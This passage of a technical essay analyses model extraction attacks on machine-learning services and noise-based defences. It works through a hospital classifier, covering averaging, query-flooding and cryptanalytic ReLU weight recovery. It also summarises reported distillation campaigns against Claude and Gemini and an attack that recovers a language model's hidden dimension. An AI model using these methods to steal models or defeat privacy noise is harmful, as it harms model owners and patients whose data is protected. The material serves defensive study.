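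The rival can still copy a linear classifier from labels alone. They can start from a patient labelled "no heart disease" and one labelled "heart disease", try the midpoint, and keep halving the interval in which the label changes. In the example, raising the first measurement from 0 changes the label at 0.5/2.3 = 0.217, and 20 halvings locate that point to within a millionth. Repeating the search for the other measurements gives every weight as a multiple of the constant. The overall scale remains unknown, but it affects only the scores, not the labels. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this attack. Another attack, which queried points near the boundary of a provisional copy, reached 99% agreement with the original classifier after 827 queries.

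### The argument against fixed noise

The example suggests a general argument:

1. An extractor wants the model that customers use.
2. Customers use the noisy model.
3. Fixed noise does not increase the number of queries needed to copy it.
4. Fixed noise therefore does not prevent copying.

The third premise is easy to check for logistic regression. The served log-odds are $(w_1+b_1)x_1+\dots+(w_d+b_d)x_d+\beta$, where $b_i$ is the noise on weight $w_i$. The attacker has to find the $d$ sums $w_i+b_i$ instead of the $d$ weights, so $d+1$ equations are still enough.

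Models in which most weights are zero are a small exception. If only ten of 1,000 weights are non-zero, an attacker who knows this may recover them from roughly a hundred random queries. Adding noise to every weight makes them all non-zero, and exact recovery then takes 1,001 queries. At Google's 2016 price, that would raise the attacker's cost from about 5 cents to 50 cents.

### Owners who want to protect the clean model

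The first premise fails if the attacker wants the clean weights. The hospital might treat its exact estimates of each risk factor as a trade secret, and fixed noise can hide them permanently. Every answer depends on the sums $w_i+b_i$, so no number of queries can separate a weight from its noise.

The protection depends on the size of the noise. In the earlier example with 25,000 records and $\lambda = 0.01$, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.078 per weight. With 20 weights, the extracted model would typically be about 0.35 away from the clean one. But a score of 0.83 would typically shift by only about 0.01, so the copy would be almost as useful to a rival who wants good predictions. Noise large enough to make the copy's predictions poor would also make the service's predictions poor, because both use the same noisy weights.

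The hospital could avoid this problem by selling two tiers, a cheap one that uses the noisy weights and an expensive one that uses the clean weights. A rival who copied the cheap tier would have a worse model than the one expensive-tier customers use. But if the classifier takes 20 measurements as input, 21 queries to the expensive tier are enough to copy the clean model. The tiers therefore protect a linear classifier only if the hospital charges a great deal for the first few queries to the expensive tier or restricts who can buy them. They could protect a deep network better, because it takes far more queries to copy. The patients' privacy guarantee would not hold against customers of the expensive tier.

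Fixed noise could also help identify a customer who leaks a copy. If each clinic receives its own draw of the noise, the hospital can subtract the clean weights from a leaked copy and see whose noise remains. But clinics that pool their copies can average away some of the noise, and the extra draws weaken the protection against membership inference, as monthly releases do. The hospital would also have to keep the clean weights or a record of the noise, which a thief could steal.

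### Noise that makes a model harder to learn

For deep networks, the third premise is less certain. The attacker usually trains a copy on the service's answers, and some functions take more examples to learn than others. Noise might make the boundary between classes more irregular and so raise the number of queries needed to copy the network. It might also lower that number, for example by making the network give the same label to most inputs.

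Training a copy of an unprotected network can take far fewer queries than the network has parameters. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists an attack on an image classifier with roughly 21 million parameters. After 60,000 queries, the copy classified 76.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.8% for the target. The attack used about one query for every 350 parameters, which is far too few to recover each parameter but enough to copy most of the useful behaviour.

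The survey also describes defences that alter the stored model. Some add neurons whose effects cancel out, or redundant layers that leave the model's function unchanged. If the answers stay the same, an attacker who trains a copy on them gets the same information, so these changes cannot make that kind of copying harder. Redundant layers might obstruct an attack that reconstructs the network layer by layer, but the survey lists this as a claim that has not been demonstrated experimentally.

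Changing how the owner trains the model is more promising because it can change the function the model computes. A model is easier to copy when it started from a network trained on public images and the attacker queries it with those same images. The survey reports that one such attack did less well against models trained from scratch. *DivQAT* (2025) builds resistance to extraction into the training of networks with rounded weights. Both approaches require new training, whereas parameter noise is appealing because the hospital can add it to a finished model.

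*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested training from scratch and defences that alter inputs or answers, and concluded that no current preventive defence stops label-only attacks on image classifiers. None of these works measures how many extra queries an attacker needs after an owner adds Gaussian noise to a finished network. A researcher could test this by copying the clean and noisy versions with the same numbers of queries, then comparing the fidelity of the copies and measuring how much accuracy customers lose.

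### What a stolen file gives the thief

If the hospital has erased the clean weights, a thief who takes the parameter file gets the served model without making any queries. For logistic regression, $d+1$ queries would have revealed the same model. The file saves the thief more work when the model is a deep network, because an exact copy might otherwise take millions of queries.

Fixed noise does not reduce what the thief gains compared with a customer. To reduce it, the hospital would have to store a file that is less useful than the service, such as one whose weights work properly only after an authorised server restores them with a key.

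### Why differential privacy does not hide the model

Noise that makes the weights differentially private hides the influence of one patient's record. Tramèr and colleagues show with an extreme example that it need not hide the model. Suppose the hospital ignores its records and sets every weight and the constant to zero. The model is the same for every dataset, so it is differentially private even with an epsilon of 0. But every query returns a score of 0.5, which means log-odds of 0, and $d+1$ queries recover the model exactly.

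The same conclusion follows from the post-processing rule. Differential privacy still holds if the hospital publishes its noisy weights in full, so it cannot guarantee that the weights stay secret. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) likewise treats protecting a trained model and protecting individual records as separate goals, even when the owner trained the model privately.

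Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to the parameters instead, so that an attacker could not use the answers to tell two similar sets of parameters apart, but they leave open how this would work. Fixed noise gives the clean weights this protection, because Gaussian noise gives two clean models that are close enough together similar probabilities of producing the same served model. It does not protect the served weights in this way, because once the hospital has drawn the noise, two different served models give different scores to at least some patients.

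Patients keep their privacy guarantee when a rival extracts the model, but only if the noise covers everything the model's answers depend on. Kernel logistic regression, for example, scores a new record by comparing it with stored training records and weighting the results, so the training records are part of the model. Tramèr and colleagues extracted such a classifier of handwritten digits, and the recovered parameters included recognisable versions of the training images. A hospital that added noise only to the weights in such a model could still expose its patients' records.

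### Copying privately trained models

*On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether differentially private training hinders extraction. DP-SGD added noise during training. As with fixed noise, the attacker then queried a single unchanging model, but this noise had influenced how the network learned.

The service in their experiments also returned counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would alter the prediction, such as "with a blood pressure 12 points lower, the model would have predicted no heart disease". These explanations help patients and doctors, but an extractor can also use them to locate the boundary between classes.

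For a linear model, an exact counterfactual and a score can give everything away in one query. Take the noisy weights from the example, $(2.3, -1.2, 0.6)$, and a patient with measurements $(0, 0, 0)$ and log-odds of −0.5. The smallest change $c$ that brings this patient to the boundary points in the same direction as the weights:

$$c = \frac{0.5}{2.3^2+1.2^2+0.6^2}\,(2.3,\,-1.2,\,0.6) \approx (0.162,\,-0.085,\,0.042).$$

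The rival can compute the weights as $0.5\,c/\|c\|^2$, which gives 2.3, −1.2 and 0.6 again. The constant is the log-odds at $(0,0,0)$. The noise does not prevent this, because the service calculates the explanation from the noisy weights. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* reports a related proof that a counterfactual and the counterfactual of that counterfactual are enough to extract a linear model with perfect fidelity.

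Ezzeddine and colleagues attacked a 16-layer network whose counterfactuals were generated by a second network, so the attacker could not solve for the weights this way. Instead, the attacker sent between 50 and 1,000 random inputs and trained a smaller network on the responses. They used two datasets. In the first, the network predicted whether housing prices in a district were above the median. In the second, it used brain-wave recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open.

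| Housing data, no noise in the explanations | Highest agreement between copy and target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% |
| Private training, noise level 0.1 | 76% |
| Private training, noise level 0.5 | 75% |

This gives only a little protection. The two classes are equally common in the housing data, so a copy that always gave the same answer would agree about half the time with a target that predicts both classes equally often. On the brain-wave data, the copy agreed with the ordinarily trained network 96% of the time, and private training seems to have reduced agreement more than it did on the housing data. It also reduced the network's own performance more. At the highest noise level, 0.9, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 85%, and the share of positive cases it found fell from 90% to 66%.

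The experiment shows that private training can make a network harder to copy when the attacker sends at most 1,000 queries. It does not show that the protection holds against more queries, because the copy's agreement with the original generally rose as the attacker sent more. Ezzeddine and colleagues report noise levels rather than epsilons, so the results cannot be matched to a particular privacy guarantee. Their description is not entirely clear about whether the attacker also trained the copy with noise. A real attacker would have no reason to do that, and it would make the defence look stronger than it is.

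Adding noise to the explanations also helped. With private training at a noise level of 0.1, it lowered the highest agreement from 76% to 70%. But it made the explanations less useful. On the housing data without private training, the highest level of explanation noise reduced the average shift in the network's confidence towards the desired class from 0.488 to 0.055.

### Recovering the weights of a ReLU network

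An attacker may want the network's weights rather than an approximate copy. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network's output is made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper, and each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. Cryptanalytic extraction, which draws on code-breaking methods, uses the creases to work out the weights.

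Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\,x_1+x_2).$$

The first neuron switches on where $2x_1 = x_2$, for example at the point (1, 2). On one side of the crease both neurons are active and the gradient of $f$ is $(7,-2)$. On the other side only the second neuron is active and the gradient is $(1,1)$. The second neuron contributes equally on both sides, so it drops out when the attacker subtracts:

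$$(7,-2)-(1,1) = (6,-3) = 3\times(2,-1).$$

The attacker now knows that the neuron's weights have the ratio 2 to −1. The factor of 3 doesn't matter, because the attacker can make up for it in the next layer.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, describe how this works for a larger network. The attacker

1. moves along a line through the input space and looks for places where the slope of the output changes,
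2. measures the gradient on each side of the crease to obtain the ratios between one neuron's weights,
3. groups the measurements that come from the same neuron and combines them,
4. works out on which side of its crease each neuron is active,
5. calculates the outputs of the recovered layer and treats them as known inputs to the next one.

The final layer has no ReLU units, so the attacker can solve for its weights with linear equations.

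Fixed noise does not interfere with any of these steps. If the hospital changes the first neuron's weights from (2, −1) to (2.1, −1.2), the crease moves and the difference in gradients becomes (6.3, −3.6). The attacker recovers the ratio of the noisy weights with the same procedure, because the noise leaves the pieces between creases flat.

In practice, these attacks require many queries and fairly small networks. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* lists an attack on networks with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters that used about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries and reached a fidelity of at least 99.98%. The standard version needs precise numerical outputs. Rounding hides the small differences it relies on, but Wu and colleagues describe a later attack that overcomes this by measuring slopes over longer distances. Other versions use only labels.

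Fixed noise would also not stop one attack on language models. These models score every possible next piece of text by multiplying a fairly short internal list of numbers by a large matrix, so the scores for different prompts can vary in only as many directions as the list has entries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used this to estimate the length of the list from the scores alone, and obtained about 768 for the small version of GPT-2. Noise added once to the matrix would change its entries but not its dimensions, so the estimate would be the same. Adding noise to the scores does interfere with the attack, but it makes the scores less useful to customers.

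### Training neurons to resemble one another

Some changes to the weights might obstruct cryptanalytic extraction even though random noise does not. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence aimed specifically at these attacks. Their method, TrainToDefend, adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons in a layer:

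$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \mu\sum_{(i,j)}\|W_i-W_j\|^2 .$$

Here $W_i$ is the list of weights entering neuron $i$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons switch on at almost the same inputs, the attacker may cross both creases at once and measure a mixture of their weights. Protecting the first layer could be enough, since existing attacks must recover it before they can reach the next one.

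Kurian and Aysu report that the defence changed accuracy by less than 1% and adds no work when the network answers queries. The attacks recovered unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours, but failed against protected ones for as long as the tests ran.

Their example doesn't support this explanation, though. It has two neurons with identical weights $a$, whose effects on the output have strengths $c_1$ and $c_2$. Crossing both creases gives a gradient difference of $c_1a + c_2a = (c_1+c_2)a$, which still has the correct ratios between the weights, although they treat it as a misleading mixture. The attacker can replace the two neurons with one of strength $c_1+c_2$ and get the same function. Mixing is a problem only if the weights are similar but unequal and the measurement crosses both creases.

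Wu and colleagues showed that a small step at a crease rarely switches more than one neuron in the first layer. They examined six protected networks that Kurian and Aysu had released, all small and trained on handwritten digits, and tried 1,571 directions at each crease the attack had found. Steps of up to about 0.00003 never switched more than one neuron. Steps of 0.0001 did so in one network, in 15 of about 300,000 measurements. Two similar neurons usually have slightly different creases, so a short enough step crosses only one of them.

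The original attack failed at the grouping stage instead. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if about ten of the 784 weight ratios agreed, however much the rest differed. This rule worked for ordinary networks, but in protected networks it matched measurements from different neurons, and a single wrong match merges two groups. In the four networks where Wu and colleagues examined the grouping, every neuron in the first layer had at least one wrong match.

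Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with SimBreak, which finds the factor that best scales one list of weights to match the other, compares the lists across all the weights they share, and checks that the same factor also fits the neurons' constants. Recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most about two parts in ten million. They did not extract the complete networks, but the defence was meant to protect the first layer.

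An attacker broke TrainToDefend by changing how to sort measurements that the old attack already collected. An owner who tests parameter noise against extraction should therefore let the attacker adapt to the noise. Adding parameter noise to TrainToDefend would not obviously help, because independent noise on each weight tends to make similar neurons less alike, which could make even the old attack's grouping rule work better.

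### Extraction from commercial services

Recent reports from AI companies concern language models rather than small classifiers, but they show what extractors want and how providers respond. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using answers from its model Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

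Google (2026) also reported frequent extraction attacks by private companies around the world. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini model to make it reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google blocked such attempts throughout 2025.

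These attackers wanted the model that customers were using, which is the assumption behind the argument against fixed noise. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic's planned defences include classifiers that detect suspicious use, behavioural fingerprints, stricter account verification and sharing information with other AI companies. Anthropic also mentions countermeasures in the product, the interface and the model, which might include changes to the answers or the weights. Google disabled accounts, strengthened its security controls and models, and notes that unauthorised distillation breaches its terms of service (Google, 2026). Neither company names parameter noise as a defence.

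Most of these measures rely on detecting unusual use. Detection is feasible when an attacker needs millions of answers, but Anthropic's figures already average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. If the hospital returns precise scores, a rival needs only 21 queries to copy its logistic regression. Any clinic might send that many in a morning, so monitoring is unlikely to reveal the attack before the rival has the model.

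## Model extraction when new noise is drawn for each query

If the hospital draws new noise for every query, a rival can recover the clean weights by averaging the answers. The noise raises some answers and lowers others, so the errors cancel. The rival's model can then be more accurate than the one the paying clinics use. The same averaging gradually removes the patients' protection against membership inference. Fixed noise keeps averaging from working because it distorts every answer to the same query in the same way.

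### Averaging away the noise

Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each weight of its logistic regression and draws it anew for every query. For a record $x$, the served log-odds are

$$(w+b)\cdot x+\beta = (w\cdot x+\beta) + b\cdot x ,$$

where $b$ is the noise. Only $b\cdot x$ changes from one answer to the next. If the record has length 1, this term has a standard deviation of 0.5, regardless of the number of weights. A clinic whose patient should get a score of 0.83 typically sees something like 0.75 or 0.89.

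The average of $k$ independent answers has an error of $0.5/\sqrt{k}$. The classifier has 20 weights and a constant, so the rival needs 21 different queries and repeats each one $k$ times.

| Repeats of each query | Typical error in the log-odds | Total queries | Cost at Google's 2016 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 21 | 1 cent |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2,100 | $1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 210,000 | $105 |

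The rival should convert each score to log-odds before averaging. The curve that turns log-odds into scores flattens near 0 and 1, so upward noise raises a score of 0.83 less than downward noise lowers it. The average score settles at about 0.819, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.51 instead of 1.59. More repeats do not correct this bias, and after 10,000 repeats the bias is about 15 times the remaining random error. Averaging the log-odds leaves no bias, because the noise is added to them directly and has a mean of zero.

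If the service returns only labels, fresh noise can even help the rival. Without noise, a record always gets the same label, which shows only which side of the boundary it is on. With fresh noise, a record of length 1 and clean log-odds of 0.4 gets the label "heart disease" 79% of the time. A rival who knows the size of the noise can work backwards from 79% to 0.4 and recover the score the hospital was trying to hide.

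Averaging is less exact for deep networks. A ReLU unit outputs 0 when its input is exactly 0, but with noise of 0.5 on the input, its average output is about 0.2. The averages still converge to a fixed function, and the rival can train a substitute on it. Fresh noise seriously hinders cryptanalytic extraction, though, because those attacks compare slopes over tiny steps. With noise of 0.5 in each answer, measuring a slope to within 0.01 over a step of 0.00003 would require repeating the query more than five trillion times at each end of the step.

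### A classifier that redraws its weights

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a defence very similar to adding fresh noise to the parameters. Their program learns a distribution of linear classifiers, chosen so that nearly any draw from it is accurate, and labels each query with a new draw. In their tests on 15 datasets, the attacker's error was typically about ten times as large as with other ways of answering.

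*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) tested the defence against stronger attacks. The most efficient ones failed because they choose queries close to the boundary between the classes, where a small change in the weights flips the label, so the answers were nearly random. Repeating each query and taking the most common label requires many queries there. The paper proves that if the service gives the wrong label with probability at most $\rho$, a majority vote multiplies the number of queries by $8/(1-2\rho)^2$, times a logarithmic factor. The fraction is 200 when $\rho$ is 40% and 20,000 when it is 49%.

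A much simpler attack succeeded. The attacker sends random records of length 1, adds up those labelled positive and subtracts those labelled negative. Most records lie far enough from the boundary to get the right label more often than not, so the sum lines up with the clean weights as its components in other directions cancel. No query has to be repeated. The attack needed at most about 10,000 queries to reduce the error in the direction of the weights to 0.1, and about ten million to reduce it to 0.001. At the paper's price of $0.0001 per query, these cost $1 and $1,000. With an error of 0.1, the copy and the original disagree on only about 3% of records spread evenly in all directions.

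*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, makes the more basic objection that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that the attacker's weights differ from the average weights, but not that the attacker's classifier is bad. The redrawn classifiers have to be accurate to be useful to customers, so an attacker who queries them gets mostly correct labels to train on.

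### The query-flooding attack

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, turned averaging into a general attack on differentially private regression services. For a model with $n$ weights, the attacker

1. chooses $n+1$ queries that give independent equations,
2. sends each query $r$ times,
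3. averages the $r$ answers to each query,
4. solves the equations for the weights and the constant.

In the experiments, the service added noise to its answers rather than to the weights, using BDPL, a defence that randomly flips labels near the decision boundary. The table shows how often the extracted logistic regression gave the same label as the original.

| Queries | Mushrooms | Irises | Bank customers |
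|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

These copies are useful but far from exact, and Li and colleagues do not report how close the recovered weights were to the originals. If a service returned scores and added noise to its weights, the attack should produce much closer copies, because each answer would contain the clean log-odds plus an error that averages to zero. Averaging randomly flipped labels gives the log-odds less directly, which may explain why agreement stopped at 88%. Li and colleagues' linear regression results are for models with no defence.

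Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, reduced the number of queries the attack needs. Their attacker starts by sending each query twice and keeps doubling the number of repeats until the 95% confidence interval for every averaged answer is narrow enough. Against BDPL and against scores rounded to two decimals, the extracted models agreed with the originals on more than 80% of test records in every dataset. The targets included small neural networks as well as logistic regressions.

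### Unpredictable noise

Li and colleagues blame the attack's success on noise that always has the same distribution. Their High-Dimensional Gaussian mechanism (HDG) therefore changes the distribution for each group of queries. The service shuffles the queries it receives from all users into groups of $n+1$, adding random queries if a group is too small. For each group, it searches for a new set of privacy budgets, one for each measurement and one for the answer. It looks for budgets that add as little noise as possible while still distorting each weight by at least a chosen factor. The service then adds noise to each query before passing it to the model, and to the model's answer.

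With HDG, the extracted logistic regressions agreed with the originals only about 50% of the time, even after 20,000 queries. The service was still about 86% accurate, compared with about 90% for a model protected by noise in the training objective. With budgets 20 times as large, agreement rose to between 55% and 63%.

However, varying the size of the noise does not stop a rival from averaging it out, because independent errors with a mean of zero cancel even if some are larger than others. If half of a rival's 10,000 answers had noise of 0.5 and the other half noise of 1, the average would still be off by only about 0.008. For linear regression, HDG's input noise and answer noise both average out this way, so enough repeated queries must eventually reveal the clean model.

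The 50% result is also hard to reconcile with a service that is right 86% of the time. A rival could ignore the equations and train a new classifier on 20,000 of the service's answers, and that classifier should do far better than chance. The experiment shows that one way of solving for the weights failed, but not whether HDG prevents copying by ordinary training. Li and colleagues also note that the search for budgets is slow for models with many measurements and that the method does not extend easily to other kinds of model.

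### Noise that grows with suspicion

Yan and colleagues take a different approach, in which the noise depends on how much a customer seems to have learned. A monitor compares each query and its answer with the training data, subtracts whatever earlier queries had already revealed, and adds the rest to a running total $L$. The owner sets a limit $L_t$, and each new answer gets a privacy budget of

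$$\varepsilon_i = \sqrt{p\,(L_t - L)} ,$$

where $p$ is a constant that depends on the total budget. Early answers get little noise, and the noise rises steeply as the total nears the limit.

In one test on a spam filter that uses 46 measurements, the owner tolerated 60% extraction. The monitor raised the alarm after 17 repeats of each query (799 queries in total), when the copy agreed with the original on 70% of test records. An older monitoring method raised it only after 36 repeats (1,692 queries), when agreement had reached 90%. With the growing noise switched on, extraction stayed between 50% and 60%. The accuracy of the service ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the budget and the limit.

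A model as simple as the hospital's is most vulnerable during the early answers. If the service returns precise scores and starts with almost no noise, a rival needs only 21 answers and could collect them through several new accounts before the noise grows on any one account. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism slows the attack but does not eliminate it, and they leave it to the service's designers to deal with colluding customers. If the hospital instead kept one total for all its clinics, heavy use by honest clinics would make everyone's answers worse.

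The monitor measures how closely a query resembles the training records, so the amount of noise depends on those records. This also raises a privacy concern for patients, because an insurer who sent an applicant's record and saw the noise jump might take that as a sign that the record was in the training data.

### Comparing the attacker's error with the users' error

These experiments measure protection in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether a defence harms users more than it hinders attackers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) propose a common measure in *Model Privacy*. The users' loss $U$ is the average squared difference between the answers with and without noise. The privacy level is the expected squared difference between the clean model and the best copy an attacker can build from $n$ answers, when the clean model is the one hardest to copy. A good defence gives a high privacy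 level for a given $U$.

Independent noise gives poor protection by this measure. For a linear model, the attacker's squared error is of the order of $U/n$. Noise of 0.5 in each answer gives $U = 0.25$, so after 10,000 queries $U/n$ is 0.000025, or 0.005 squared, as in the averaging example. The error shrinks more slowly for flexible methods such as nearest neighbours, which predict from the most similar records queried, but it still tends towards zero.

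Noise that is correlated between answers is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues consider noise whose correlation between two answers $k$ queries apart falls as $k^{-\gamma}$. After $n$ queries, this adds a term of the order of $U n^{-\gamma}$ to the attacker's squared error. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and 10,000 queries, that term is about 16% of $U$, compared with 0.01% for independent noise on a linear model. In the extreme case, the service adds the same constant to every answer, and the attacker's error stays at $U$ however many queries they make.

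Both fresh and fixed parameter noise fit this framework. Fresh noise gives each answer an independent error, $b_i\cdot x_i$, while fixed noise uses the same $b$ for every answer, so the errors are $b\cdot x_i$. Fixed noise therefore hides the clean model far better for the same loss to users. But the framework measures distance to the clean model, and a rival who only wants answers as good as the clinics get does not need to recover that model.

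Wang and colleagues get the best results from noise designed around the queries and the attacker's method. Their "Order Disguise" defends against an attacker who fits polynomials by making the answers look as though they came from a polynomial of higher degree. The attacker then fits an overly complex curve that predicts badly on other inputs. In a simulation with 20 to 500 queries, only this defence caused a larger error for the attacker than for users. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to steal the model.

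This design requires the owner to know how the attacker will fit the copy and to see the whole batch of queries before answering any of them, which a query service often cannot do. The theory also assumes that attackers and honest users send similar queries. None of these conditions holds when a rival sends artificial records one at a time and expects an immediate answer to each.

Wang and colleagues also tested a classifier of toxic comments trained on about 160,000 examples. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 85% accuracy. Randomly shuffling the class scores of some answers, a form of independent noise, hardly hindered the attacker. Their method, "Misleading Shift", pushes every answer towards the class that is most common among the queries. The resulting copies labelled almost everything as that class.

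With two classes, this adds the same constant to the log-odds of every answer in the batch, so the ranking of the comments does not change. A rival who suspected the shift could probably correct most of it by testing the copy on a small set of labelled comments and moving its threshold. The reported results come from attackers who did not adapt.

### Noise on the inputs

Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, combines a systematic distortion with fresh noise, so that averaging cannot recover the clean weights. For a model with one measurement $x$, centred on zero, and a slope of $\beta$, the service replaces the input with

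$$g(x) = x + \gamma\,(x+\lambda\epsilon) ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a new standard Gaussian draw for each query. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the size of the distortion and of the random part. An attacker who sends unlimited queries and fits a line gets a slope of $(1+\gamma)\beta$ instead of $\beta$. The average squared error for users is

$$(\beta\gamma)^2\,(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\lambda^2) .$$

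Suppose the true slope is 2, $\gamma = 0.25$, $\lambda = 1$ and $x$ has a variance of 1. The attacker's estimate converges to 2.5, and users get answers with a typical error of about 0.71. In logistic regression this is the error in the log-odds, and the scores may change much less because the input noise shifts extreme values the most, and their scores are already close to 0 or 1. If the measurements are correlated, the owner can also choose the signs of the distortions so that they partly cancel in the users' answers.

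For a linear model, noise on the inputs has the same effect as changing the slope once from 2 to 2.5 and then adding fresh noise of 0.5 to each answer. Averaging removes the fresh noise but leaves the changed slope, just as it would leave fixed noise added to the weights. Grana accepts that an attacker with enough queries could still copy the served model. The method is meant for cases where the true slope is itself valuable, for example because it shows how much an advertisement increases sales.

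Even the true slope is safe only if the attacker does not know $\lambda$. The answers scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of $\beta\gamma\lambda$, which is 0.5 in the example. An attacker who knows that $\lambda = 1$ can divide 0.5 by 1, subtract the result from 2.5, and recover the true slope of 2. Grana suggests that the owner would have to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at random. Fixed Gaussian noise on the weights does not have this weakness, because knowing the scale of the noise does not reveal its value.

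### What repeated draws reveal about patients

Fresh noise weakens the patients' guarantee in the same way as the monthly releases described earlier, only much faster. By the rule in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), $k$ draws of Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ protect only as well as one draw of size $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) gives the version for releases with different amounts of noise. If release $i$ can shift the bell curve the attacker sees by at most $\mu_i$ standard deviations, all the releases together are no more revealing than a single shift of

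$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_k^2} .$$

In the earlier example with 25,000 patients and $\lambda = 0.01$, the noise was 0.078 per weight and one patient could move the weights by at most 0.008. One draw therefore has a $\mu$ of about 0.1. If the hospital drew new noise of the same size for every query, $\mu$ would grow to 1 after 100 queries and to 10 after 10,000.

| Queries answered | Highest attack accuracy, fixed noise | Highest attack accuracy, fresh noise | Most members identified at 0.1% false positives, fresh noise |
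|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 52.1% | 69.7% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 52.1% | 94.9% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

These limits assume an attacker who knows all the other records and sends the most revealing queries, so an insurer with only one applicant's blood tests would be much less successful. But if the hospital draws new noise for each query, it cannot prove a useful limit after a few thousand queries.

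The hospital could restore the original guarantee for 10,000 queries by making the fresh noise 100 times larger, or 7.8 per weight. But in the worked example for linear classifiers, noise of that size largely determined the diagnosis.

HDG does not solve this problem. Its privacy proof adds up the budgets for the measurements within one query, but not across successive queries. The mushroom data have 22 measurements with an average budget of 1 each, so even the first answer has an epsilon of about 22, which is far too high to limit membership inference.

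### Storing answers and limiting queries

An obvious fix is to give the same answer to repeated queries. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) presents a defence that adds noise to scores. It assumes that customers rarely or never repeat a query, and suggests storing the noisy answers in case they do. *ADAGE* (2025) presents a defence for models that classify the nodes in a network. This defence still prevented copying when the attacker repeated each query up to 200 times, but the paper also suggests reusing the noise for repeated queries as further protection.

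Storing exact queries is not enough, because a rival can change a blood pressure from 140 to 140.001 and get new noise. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an existing attack of this kind, which averages the answers to several altered versions of an input. *MemGuard* (2019) describes a countermeasure in which the service rounds every measurement, computes a hash (a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input) from the rounded record, and seeds the random number generator with it. Slightly different queries then usually get the same noise, and the service does not have to store anything.

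If the hospital added Gaussian noise to the weights, it would have to mix a secret key into the hash. Otherwise a rival who knew the procedure could calculate the noise and subtract it. *MemGuard* assumes that the attacker can calculate the random number, but its noise takes only two possible values for each query and was designed for such an attacker.

Tying the noise to the query also means that if the noise causes an input to be misclassified, it is misclassified every time. *ADS-C* (2026), which defends classifiers with changes that depend only on the input, notes this problem but suggests that customers may prefer it to answers that keep changing. For example, a clinic that repeated a query would get the same diagnosis each time, even if it was wrong.

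None of this protects a linear model from a rival who sends different queries. Suppose the rival sends 210,000 random records of length 1 and finds the weights that best fit all the answers. If the noise in each answer is independent, the typical error per weight is about 0.005, the same as from 21 queries repeated 10,000 times. Rounding does not prevent this, because 20 measurements with ten rounded values each still allow $10^{20}$ different records. The limits on membership inference also weaken with every new record, because each one brings a new draw of noise around the clean weights.

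*CREDIT* (2026) argues that repeating queries and averaging the answers is not worthwhile for an attacker with a limited number of queries. In its experiments, repetition left fewer different queries, and the copy's accuracy collapsed. This is a good argument for deep networks, whose boundaries an attacker can learn only from many different inputs. It does not apply to the hospital's logistic regression, for which 21 different queries are enough. It also does not show that the noise works, because an attacker who trains on many different noisy answers averages out much of the noise without repeating a query.

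The service could also increase the noise each time a query is repeated. If the variance doubled with every repeat, then by the rule for combining releases, $\mu$ could never exceed $\sqrt{2}$ times its value for a single answer. But the noise in the tenth answer would have about 23 times the standard deviation of the noise in the first, and a rival could again avoid the increase by varying the queries.

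Limiting the number of queries helps only if the limit is low and applies to all customers combined. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 2,100 queries. If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, a rival could send them in one day with 21 accounts, or in three weeks with one. The campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 accounts. The hospital cannot tell which customers are sharing answers, so a privacy guarantee has to count all customers' queries together. A hundred honest clinics sending 100 queries a day each would bring that total to 10,000 on the first day.

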